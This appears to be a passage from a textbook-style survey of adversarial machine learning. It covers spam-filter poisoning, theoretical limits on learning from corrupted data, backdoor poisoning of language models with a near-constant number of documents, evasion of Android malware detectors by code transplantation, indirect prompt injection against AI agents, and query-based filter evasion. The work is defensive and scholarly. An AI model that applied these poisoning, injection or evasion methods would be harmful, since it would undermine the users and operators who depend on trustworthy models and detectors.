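Huang and colleagues tried four versions of the dictionary attack. One used the Aspell spelling checker's word list, two used lists of 25,000 and 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups, and the fourth was an idealised "optimal" attack. Half of the 10,000 original training messages were spam, and the attacker's share of the training set ranged from zero to 10%. The 101 messages that Nelson reports were enough in every version.

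The filter's scoring formula, which Nelson gives in full, shows how so few messages can do this. For a particular word, let n(s) and n(h) be the numbers of spam and ham training messages that contain it, and let N(s) and N(h) be the total numbers of spam and ham messages. SpamBayes first computes

P = N(h)·n(s) / (N(h)·n(s) + N(s)·n(h))

This is the word's frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and ham. To avoid extreme scores for words it has rarely seen, the filter then mixes P with a neutral prior x = 0.5, which has strength s = 1:

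score = (s·x + n·P) / (s + n), where n = n(s) + n(h)

Take a filter with 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a word that has occurred in ten hams and no spam. P is 0, and the score is 0.5/11, or about 0.05, which is strong evidence of ham. After 100 attack messages containing the word,

P = (5,000 × 100) / (5,000 × 100 + 5,100 × 10) = 0.907

and the score is (0.5 + 110 × 0.907)/111, or about 0.90. The same 100 messages hardly affect a common word.

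| Word in the ordinary mail | Score before | Score after 100 attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 10 hams, no spam | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 hams, 500 spams | 0.20 | 0.23 |

When SpamBayes classifies a message, it uses at most 150 words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. Sixteen attack messages would be enough to push the word seen in ten hams above 0.6, where it starts to count as evidence of spam.

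Poisoning a single rare word would achieve little, because that word is unlikely to appear in future mail. But most of a language's words are rare, and a typical email contains several of them. By poisoning tens of thousands of words, the attacker can affect the rare words in almost every legitimate message without having to predict which ones will appear.

Under the same formula, an attacker who can add messages only to the spam class has no strong way to make a word look innocent. Adding spam that omits a word does lower its score, because N(s) rises while n(s) stays the same, but 100 such messages would lower the common word's score in the table only from 0.200 to 0.197.

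BogoFilter, Mozilla's Thunderbird and SpamAssassin use the same learning algorithm as SpamBayes. Nelson expects an attack to do less damage to SpamAssassin because that filter combines the learned score with hand-written rules. Nelson also reproduces real emails that look suspiciously like these attacks, with many unusual words and no advertisement.

Huang and colleagues also tested the focused attack, which targets a single expected email. They used 200 target emails, an inbox of 5,000 messages that was half spam, and an attacker who guessed each word of the target with a probability of one half. (Nelson's dissertation gives the inbox as 10,000 messages.) They again varied the attacker's share from zero to 10% and found that small shares were highly effective. But Nelson's results at 1% show that guessing half the words usually made the filter classify the target as "unsure", not as spam.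 The formula suggests that this happens because the guessed words' scores move towards 0.9 while the others stay where they were, which gives the filter strong evidence both for and against spam.

The group's defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each candidate message before adding it to the training set. The defender trains one filter on a base set and another on the same set plus the candidate, then compares their accuracy on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If the candidate causes substantially more errors, the defender discards it. RONI rejected every dictionary message, and each one's effect on the error rate was more than five standard deviations from the median.

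The defence makes the filter misclassify more legitimate mail even when nobody attacks. A filter trained on 1,000 uncensored messages classified 98% of ham and 80% of spam correctly. After RONI removed the messages it flagged as harmful, the filter classified 95% of ham and 87% of spam correctly. Huang and colleagues describe this as a minor impact, but the share of legitimate mail it misclassified rose from 2% to 5%.

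RONI works well against dictionary messages because each one causes noticeable harm on its own. A focused message contains far fewer words and is designed to affect the classification of an email that has not arrived yet, so it may cause few errors on the quiz set. An attacker could also spread the damage over many messages, each with too little effect for RONI to reject it. RONI also needs a new training run for every candidate message, which takes little compute for a model based on word counts but a lot for a large neural network.

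### A limit that applies to every algorithm

SpamBayes was unusually fragile, and a better algorithm would have resisted a dictionary attack for longer. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit on what any algorithm can achieve. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β. Otherwise, with probability β, the attacker supplies any example with any label. The attacker knows the algorithm, the true rule and the distribution of the data, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li showed that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε if

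β ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

For a target error of 5%, the algorithm can tolerate a corruption rate of less than 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. The result holds for every non-trivial concept class, meaning any set of possible rules in which two rules agree on some inputs and disagree on others.

For the proof, suppose 5% of a company's mail consists of newsletters from one sender, and two rules disagree only about whether those newsletters are spam. In a training set of 105 messages, 100 are genuine, including five newsletters correctly labeled "spam". The attacker supplies the other five messages, which are also newsletters but are labeled "ham". If the newsletters were really ham, the five genuine ones would be labeled "ham" and the attacker could supply five labeled "spam", so the learner would receive exactly the same data. Whichever label it chooses for the newsletters is wrong in one of the two cases,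 which gives it an error rate of 5%. The attacker supplies 5 of the 105 messages, or 4.8%.

An attacker who can choose which genuine examples to replace needs to control even less of the data. Changing the labels on half of the newsletters also produces a tie and affects only 2.5% of the data.

This is a worst case. The proof requires a block of inputs of exactly the right size that no other data help to classify, and an attacker who can put false labels on them. An outsider whose messages all receive correct labels cannot send the newsletters marked "ham". A defender with even a small trusted sample may be able to tell which label is right. In practice, a learner trained on data with 5% corruption may therefore have an error rate well below 5%.

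A real learner may also do far worse than the limit, because the theorem does not guarantee that any particular algorithm will come close to it. With 1% corruption, the theorem rules out guaranteeing an error below about 1%, but SpamBayes became unusable when 1% of its training messages were poisoned.

The error rate in the theorem is also an average over ordinary data, which can hide the harm an attacker wants to cause. If 0.5% of a company's incoming mail is from one competitor, a filter that blocks every message from that competitor can still have an error rate under 1%. Backdoors are a more extreme case, since the trigger may never occur in ordinary data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoor attacks on classifiers for two standard sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing. The attacks succeeded at least 96.7% of the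 time in every condition, yet accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points, even with 20% of the training data poisoned. Flipping labels, by contrast, visibly reduced accuracy on clean images.

### Fractions and absolute numbers

Kearns and Li measure corruption as a fraction of the data, and early work on poisoning large language models did the same. A common assumption was that the attacker controls 0.1% of the text used for pretraining, the initial training on text from the web. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, so larger training sets would seem to make poisoning harder.

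Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

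The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, which is a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and all the models trained on 250 or more poisoned documents ended above 200.

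Larger models learn more from each example, which might have compensated for the dilution. The runs with half and double the text are evidence against this being the full explanation, because the attack remained about equally effective when the amount of clean data changed but the model size did not. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models by training them further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that got a model to comply with harmful requests.

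SpamBayes' formula is a simple illustration of how this could happen. A hundred attack messages give a word that never occurs in ordinary mail a score of 0.995, whether the filter has seen 10,000 ordinary messages or ten million. If a word occurs in ten ordinary messages, 100 attack messages raise its score to about 0.90. If ordinary mail then grows tenfold, the word will be in about 100 ordinary messages, and 100 attack messages will raise its score only to 0.50. The attacker would need about 1,000 to reach 0.90 again. A language model is far more complicated than a table of word scores, but a rare trigger resembles the unseen word in that additional clean text contains no evidence against what the model learns from the poison.

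*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) is one of several studies from 2026 that test how far the result extends. It considers an attacker who trains and publishes a model. In 161 fine-tuning runs, whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, and no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an effect that needs no trigger. They tried to make models prefer one company to a rival, such as Boeing to Airbus, and reported their results by the share of poisoned tokens. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, and the table uses this ratio to convert the shares into numbers of poisoned tokens for two of their five model sizes. The last column gives the change, in percentage points,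 in how often the model preferred the attacker's choice.

| Model parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | +20.7 |

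The number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift much better than their share of the training data does. Models with similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts even when the shares differed by a factor of ten, although model size also varied and could account for part of the pattern. The effect weakened after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer users' requests. The shift in the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) was then only two or three points at all three shares.

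The number needed depends on the behaviour. Souly and colleagues name more complex behaviours as an open question, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues have since tried a harder behaviour, using a backdoor meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They poisoned the pretraining text of models that they then turned into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.

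In one series of runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues reduced the poison from 0.1% of the text to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command. The success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. The low figures are imprecise, because each comes from a single training run and the attack succeeded slightly less often at an intermediate dose of 0.01% than at the smallest dose. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together and their effects cannot be separated. Still, 2,500 documents barely worked here, although that is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable at the same dose, so this weak result may not hold for much larger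 models.

One result contradicts the absolute-number view. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that gives a model a covert liking for a person, country or religion. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. No trigger set the poisoned examples apart in this comparison, so clean examples may have directly offset their effect, much as additional ham offsets the poisoning of a word that already occurs in ordinary mail.

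Shares also seem to be the natural unit for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of pretraining text than backdoor studies do and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. If ε is the corrupted share, their results approximately follow

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

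They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with ε near a well-behaved optimum, a should generally be 2, so a tenfold increase in the share would do a hundred times the damage. The exponents for their trained models were not whole numbers, and both C and a changed with model size and the length of training. The damage therefore depends on model size and training length as well as on the share.

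Theory has not yet explained the near-constant number of poisoned points. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which an attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and changes the labels. Both the number of points and the size of the change are limited, but the attacker can trade one for the other. To keep a given success rate when π is small, α must grow as π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier, but only as π^(−1/4) for a model that learns its own features. Poisoning a hundredth as many points therefore takes a trigger ten times as strong for the linear classifier and about three times as strong for the feature-learning model. Adding clean data also lowers π, so with 20 times as much clean data and the same number of poisoned points, the feature-learning model would require a trigger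 about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues left their trigger unchanged over a similar range and saw no comparable loss in success rate.

An attacker who posts text on the web does not directly choose how many poisoned documents enter the training data, even when that number is the right measure. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a public web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed an open-source set of quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues allow for lower rates and put the range at 100,000 to a million pages, which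 they consider feasible with automated posting. Other developers' filters may admit more or less, and the estimate does not account for websites that block automated comments.

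## What the attacker controls in the test data

A comment on a web page has only a small chance of entering a language model's training data, but it reaches a finished model directly if the model reads that page while carrying out a task. In the secure-learning game, an attacker who can influence only the inputs to a finished model has A(eval) and nothing else. Control over those inputs comes in three kinds:

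- **Free choice.** The attacker writes the whole input and may submit anything. Someone typing into a chatbot has this kind of control.
- **Perturbation.** The attacker starts from a particular input and may change it only within limits. A malicious program must still do its job after the changes, and an advertisement must still sell something.
- **Partial authorship.** The attacker writes one part of the input and other people write the rest. The sender of an email has this kind of control over an AI assistant that reads the email at its user's request.

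The US government's taxonomy of attacks has separate entries for direct prompting, evasion and indirect prompt injection, which roughly match these three kinds (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*).

An attacker who can choose any input can easily get past a spam filter by sending a one-line greeting, but the greeting doesn't advertise anything. Free choice of input is more useful to an attacker who wants the model's output, such as a user trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, because any wording that produces the explanation will do. An attacker trying to evade a filter usually has an input whose content they want to preserve, so the threat model has to specify how much of it they can change without defeating their purpose.

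### Budgets and costs

The most common way to state this is a perturbation budget. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the attacker may choose any x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The set of permitted inputs is called a norm ball, and its shape depends on how the threat model measures distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. Biggio and Roli explain that attacks on images under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget tend to alter every pixel slightly, which looks like faint blurring. Attacks under an ℓ1 budget tend to alter a few pixels a lot, which looks like scattered grains of salt and pepper.

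Biggio and Roli add a lower and an upper bound for each feature. For example, a pixel has to stay between 0 and 255. If the attacker cannot change a feature, both bounds equal its present value. If the attacker can add instructions to a program but not remove any, the lower bound on each instruction count is its present value.

A norm-ball constraint lets the attacker make any change within the ball without penalty, but none outside it. This is reasonable for images if the ball contains only pictures that people cannot tell from the original. It is a poor model of a spammer, who can disguise any word but may lose a few customers with each one.

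A cost function c(x, x′) fits the spammer better. The attacker looks for the cheapest input that the classifier accepts:

c*(x) = min c(x, x′), over all x′ that f classifies as harmless

Lowd and Meek studied evasion in terms of its cost to the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues had already used such costs for defence. They worked out the attacker's best evasion in advance and built a classifier to detect it, which assumes that the designer knows the attacker's costs. Huang and colleagues also point out that real attackers rarely need to minimise the cost of evasion, only to keep it low enough. Suppose an advertisement earns 100 dollars and each disguised word loses 5 dollars in sales. If the filter lets the advertisement through after eight words have changed, the spammer still earns 60 dollars. The spammer earns nothing at 20 words, so the value of the message and the cost per word imply a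 budget of 19 words.

The two descriptions lead to different attacks when the attacker has budget to spare. Researchers working on image classifiers initially looked for the smallest change that causes an error, because they were studying how unstable the networks were. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that attackers would do the same. An attacker with a budget of ε has no reason to stop at the decision boundary, and going well past it makes the attack more likely to work if their copy of the classifier is imperfect. Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier against maximum-confidence attacks at a series of increasing budgets and plotting its accuracy at each. A classifier that is more accurate than another without an attack may be less accurate at every budget that matters.

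### What a writable feature is worth

For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how limiting the features an attacker can change affects the budget they need. For example, a detector might multiply four features by the weights (2, 1, 1, 0.5), add the results and block any input whose total is above a threshold. Suppose a malicious input scores 2.0 above that threshold.

An attacker who can lower every feature by ε lowers the score by (2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)ε, or 4.5ε. To reach the threshold, the attacker must lower each feature by 2.0/4.5, or about 0.44. If the attacker can change only the last two features, the score falls by 1.5ε, and each of the two must fall by 2.0/1.5, or about 1.33.

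In general, let m be the margin by which the input exceeds the threshold, and let W be the set of features the attacker can write (the attacker's leverage, which is one of the four dimensions of a threat model called FAIL). Moving feature i by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, and no other change of that size lowers it further. The smallest sufficient budget is therefore

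ε* = m / Σ|wᵢ|, summed over the features i in W

This brings the score exactly to the threshold, so the attacker needs slightly more. If W contains only features with zero weight, no budget is enough. The same reasoning gives the budget under the other norms, with the sum replaced by the largest weight of any feature in W for ℓ1, and by the square root of the sum of those features' squared weights for ℓ2.

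| Limit on | All four features writable | Last two writable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| Total change (ℓ1) | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The formula also helps to judge a defence. Before 2010, researchers working on spam filters proposed spreading weight more evenly over the features, so that a spammer would have to change more words. Suppose the detector's total weight of 4.5 is spread evenly, with 1.125 on each feature, and the margin is still 2.0. An attacker with a limit on total change now needs 1.78 instead of 1.00, so the defence works against someone who alters a few features a lot. It doesn't help against an attacker who shifts all four features slightly, because the sum of the weights has not changed. An attacker who can write only the last two features now needs 0.89 per feature instead of 1.33, because the defence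 has moved weight onto those features. A designer who knows which features attackers can write would do better to move weight away from them, provided the others still predict well.

For a nonlinear classifier, the gradient at x replaces the weights, and the result is only an approximation for small changes.

### From feature vectors to working objects

So far, the attacker has been able to raise or lower each writable feature directly. But the attacker has to send an actual email, and some feature vectors match no possible email. Suppose a filter records a message's length in words and which words it contains. A vector with a length of three and ten different words present might score very well, but a three-word email can't contain ten different words. Other vectors match emails that could be sent but that nobody could read. Huang and colleagues listed this among the reasons evasion is harder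 in practice than in theory: an attacker who knows exactly how the system computes its features may still be unable to design an object with the desired values.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attack on real objects requires. The problem space is the set of actual emails, programs or images, and a feature mapping φ turns an object z into its vector x = φ(z). The attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to z so that the classifier accepts φ(T(z)), subject to four constraints:

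1. **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain edits, such as adding code to a program but not deleting any.
2. **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this relative to a chosen set of tests.
3. **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
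4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes must survive routine processing that involves no learning, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

An edit made to change one feature often changes others. A call to a system function needs valid parameters and imported libraries, and the detector may count those as features too. If δ is the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, the result is

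φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Suppose δ would lower the score in the earlier example by 2.1, which is enough to cross the margin of 2.0. If the necessary library raises the score by 0.3, the net reduction is only 1.8 and the detector still blocks the program. Side effects can also help the attacker, but in software the attacker can rarely calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if some permitted feature vector evades the classifier. They also prove that such a vector guarantees a real attack if the attacker can produce an object for every permitted vector. Attackers come close to meeting this condition with digital images because they can set each pixel independently, but physical attacks are more constrained. In one attack on face recognition, the attacker wore printed spectacle frames, so the colours had to be printable and the pattern had to work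 as the head turned.

The first result lets defenders rule out real attacks by showing that no vector within some budget evades the classifier, but only if the budget permits every vector that a real object could have. For example, a guarantee against changes to 20 features does not cover a practical edit to a program that changes 50.

### The attack on Android malware detectors

Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on Drebin, a linear SVM that classifies Android apps by the permissions, web addresses, code components and other items they contain. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version with more even weights. Their attacker had perfect knowledge of both. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious, and held out a random third of all the apps as the test set.

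The attacker cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplanted them into malicious ones. Each piece sat behind a condition that was always false, so the code never ran. Program-analysis tools would struggle to recognise the condition as false, so they did not remove the code. The attacker could not delete anything. To avoid suspicion, the attacker could add at most one permission per transplant, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

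For both detectors, every app that the procedure successfully generated evaded detection. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes. The attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, but the finished apps looked much the same as those made to evade Drebin, and most were within the normal range for harmless apps in measures such as size. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how secure Sec-SVM is. One transplant can bring in many features, so the extra ones take the attacker little effort.

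The success rate excluded apps on which the transplantation software failed, and the test of preserved behaviour was whether the altered apps installed and started on an emulator. Both choices mattered. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran the original code on 100 malicious apps for each detector. The code built only four altered apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and none of the four worked when run. After the researchers repaired one fault, every app built and installed, but all 50 that they ran failed because Android rejected some of the transplanted classes. After a second repair, all 50 ran, but only 32 or 38 (the paper gives both figures) still made the same system calls as the original malware.

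The repaired attack also shows that side effects can be large. The number of feature changes predicted during its search averaged 5.0 against Drebin and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the finished apps differed in an average of 20.7 and 26.6 features, respectively.

Scano and colleagues then built an attack that makes much smaller edits and can disguise components already in the app as well as add new ones. It evaded both detectors every time, changing an average of 1.0 features for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, whose even weights forced the attacker to make more changes. Of the 50 apps they ran, 46 passed the stricter test of behaviour. So the 2019 experiment overstated how well its method worked, but its main conclusion, that an attacker can evade these detectors with working malware, still holds.

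If the attacker can only add features, another defence is to use a classifier whose maliciousness score never falls when a feature is added, so the attacker cannot lower it. In a linear model, this means having no negative weights. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a version for Windows malware that reduced the detection rate by an average of 13% and produced many false alarms. They also suggest that an attacker might get around the defence by transplanting a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app, instead of adding harmless code to a malicious one. The defence also depends on the attacker being unable to remove or disguise features, which Scano and colleagues' attacker can do.

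*DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware detection benchmark, ELSA-RAMD, with separate tracks for attacks on feature vectors and attacks on the apps themselves, because a vector that evades detection may not correspond to a working app.

### Writing part of a language model's input

A language model that acts as an agent reads text from several authors. Its input can be written as

(s, u, d₁, a, d₂)

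where s is the developer's system instructions, u is the user's request, and d₁, a and d₂ are parts of a document, web page or tool output that the agent has retrieved. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes only a, and tries to make the agent do something the user did not ask for.

The attacker cannot write to s, u, d₁ or d₂, but has almost complete control over a. A norm budget is of little use here because a has no original version to resemble. The attacker is limited by where the segment appears, how long it can be, and whether anyone else will read it. For instance, a seller might control one product review and have to keep it plausible to shoppers.

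An attacker who controls only a small segment of the input can still have a large effect. A language model, for example, receives instructions and retrieved content as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between them, so one sentence in a retrieved document can change how the model treats everything else. In a filter that adds up word weights, by contrast, innocent text elsewhere in a message can outweigh what the attacker wrote.

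Anthropic lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts as places where a browser agent may encounter an attacker's text. Coding agents read other people's files, settings and error messages. A developer cannot stop outsiders from writing these things, but can limit which of them an agent reads and what it can do afterwards.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each participant controlled a fixed portion of one external source, such as an email or a file. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called software tools were the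 most vulnerable, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for those operating a graphical interface and 2.51% for those writing code.

These attackers had little control but a great deal of information. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. In one respect, though, the rates understate the danger, because they average over every attempt, including those of inexperienced participants, while an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

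*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured a higher average with prepared attacks. It placed the attacker's text in file names, file contents, settings, terminal output and archives that agents encountered during 40 long computing tasks. The attacks influenced the agent's actions in an average of 19.6% of runs across 19 models, and in 41.9% for the most vulnerable model. The two studies are not directly comparable, because *INFUSE* included several small and older models, gave every agent broad command-line access, and did not require the attack to stay hidden.

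Results also depend heavily on whether the attacker can revise the text. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents against a collection of injections, most of them found on live websites. Used unchanged, the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. A program then rewrote each failed injection in response to what the agent had done, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and to 95.41% for Kimi K2, the least resistant. The program could change the wording, formatting and position of the injected text, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The attacker's control was the same throughout, and the increase came from repeated probing.

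The attacker's aim mattered as well. Against Claude Sonnet 5, revised injections succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to alter the agent's answer, but on 7.90% where the agent had to change something in an application. Models can often recognise an injection, but that does not help much. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed one, it had flagged the page as an attack when Chen and colleagues asked it separately.

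Some newer systems do much better. The Decoder reported in 2026, based on Anthropic's own documentation, that no attack succeeded against a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, an agent that reads thousands of pages written by strangers could still fail regularly.

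## How queries turn control into information

The program that rewrote failed injections against browser agents was making queries. Each time, it chose an input, which requires control, and read the response, which provides information. Query access therefore belongs to both parts of a threat model.

An attacker can have control or information without having both. A criminal who emails malware to a stranger chooses the input but may never learn whether the stranger's scanner blocked it. An employee who reads an email filter's quarantine log sees the filter's decisions but may not control which messages arrive. A spammer who opens an account with a webmail service has both, because they can send test messages to the account and check which ones reach the inbox.

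The spammer who could add any ten words to the pharmacy advertisement but did not know the filter's weights could have succeeded with queries. The advertisement needs two of the 200 useful words to get through, and ten random words rarely include two. Suppose the spammer can test messages against the filter and has another blocked message that needs only one useful word. Ten random words get that message through about 4% of the time, so about 50 tests will produce two successful batches. Testing five words from each successful batch then shows which half contains the useful word. Together, the two halves give the spammer ten words that include the two the advertisement needs.

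### What query access is worth

The value of query access depends on how many queries the attacker can make, how much each response reveals, what each query costs, and how likely it is to expose the attacker.

A response that is only a label, "spam" or "ham", carries at most one bit, so twenty such responses can distinguish at most 2²⁰ classifiers, about a million. A numerical score can reveal far more. If a filter adds up D weighted features and shows the total, an attacker can recover the whole filter from D + 1 queries by solving linear equations, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion*. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the attacker needs 50,001 queries.

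Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, classified 164 attacks on image classifiers by what they assume about the attacker's access and data. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best attack that used only labels succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used the scores for every class almost always succeeded. Many commercial services return scores for only the top few classes, but just one of the 164 attacks was designed for that setting. When Suya and colleagues adapted a full-score attack to this setting, it mostly did worse than an attack that ignored the scores and used only the labels, so the extra detail in a response helps an attacker little without a method that uses it well.

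Queries also cost money and attract attention. *Classifier Evasion* counts queries as a second cost, in addition to the cost of altering the message, and notes that attackers reduce the risk of detection by opening several accounts or probing slowly. If each query has an independent 0.1% chance of getting the attacker blocked, the chance of completing q queries is 0.999^q, which is 37% for 1,000 queries and less than 0.01% for 10,000. An attacker who has the model on their own computer can query it without limit, even if encryption hides its parameters.

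### Reverse engineering a linear filter

Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a cheap way past a filter. Their attacker has an ideal message xᵃ that the filter blocks, one other message that it accepts, and a cost aᵢ for changing each feature i by one unit. An altered message x therefore costs

c(xᵃ, x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Each query returns only a label. The attacker succeeds by finding an accepted message that costs at most k times as much as the lowest-cost accepted message. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features n, so it may grow like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ.

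If the filter is linear and its features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close to the cheapest message as they like:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the accepted one. At some point the label flips, and the feature that flipped it must have a nonzero weight.
2. Use binary search on that feature to locate the boundary, then step a known distance away from it.
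3. From there, change each of the other features in turn until the label flips. The further a feature has to move, the smaller its weight.
4. Divide each weight by the cost of changing that feature. Go back to the ideal message and change only the feature with the highest ratio until the filter accepts the message.

Changing one feature is enough because the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost gives any reduction in the score at the lowest cost. For the detector with weights (2, 1, 1, 0.5) and a margin of 2.0, suppose that changing the first feature costs 5 per unit and changing any other costs 1. Lowering the second feature by 2.0 costs 2, while lowering the first by 1.0 reduces the score by the same amount but costs 5.

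Features that record only whether a word is present are harder to analyse. Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given word can ever affect the label, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. But if every added or removed word counts equally, the attacker can still find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the accepted message and undoes any change that is not needed to get past the filter. They also replace pairs of changes with a single new one where they can, and continue until neither step is possible.

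Lowd and Meek tried this on two kinds of spam filter, which were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and used more than 250,000 features. The attacker used either a list of 23,000 English words or lists of 1,000. The shorter lists did almost as well, and Lowd and Meek considered the number of queries reasonable.

Some classifiers resist this kind of search. Suppose a filter accepts exactly two messages, and the attacker knows only the less useful one. Every other query returns "blocked" until the attacker sends the more useful one, which could take on the order of 2ⁿ attempts. This is the protection Barreno asked about, where concealing something makes the attacker's task prohibitively hard, but a filter that accepts only two messages is useless for email.

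### When one class is convex

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the analysis to classifiers with one convex class. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers qualify, and so do anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

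They call the attacker's task near-optimal evasion. The attacker knows the family of classifiers but not which member they face. Using polynomially many queries, they must find an accepted point x with

c(xᵃ, x) ≤ (1 + ε) · c*

where c* is the cost of the cheapest accepted point and ε is the permitted excess.

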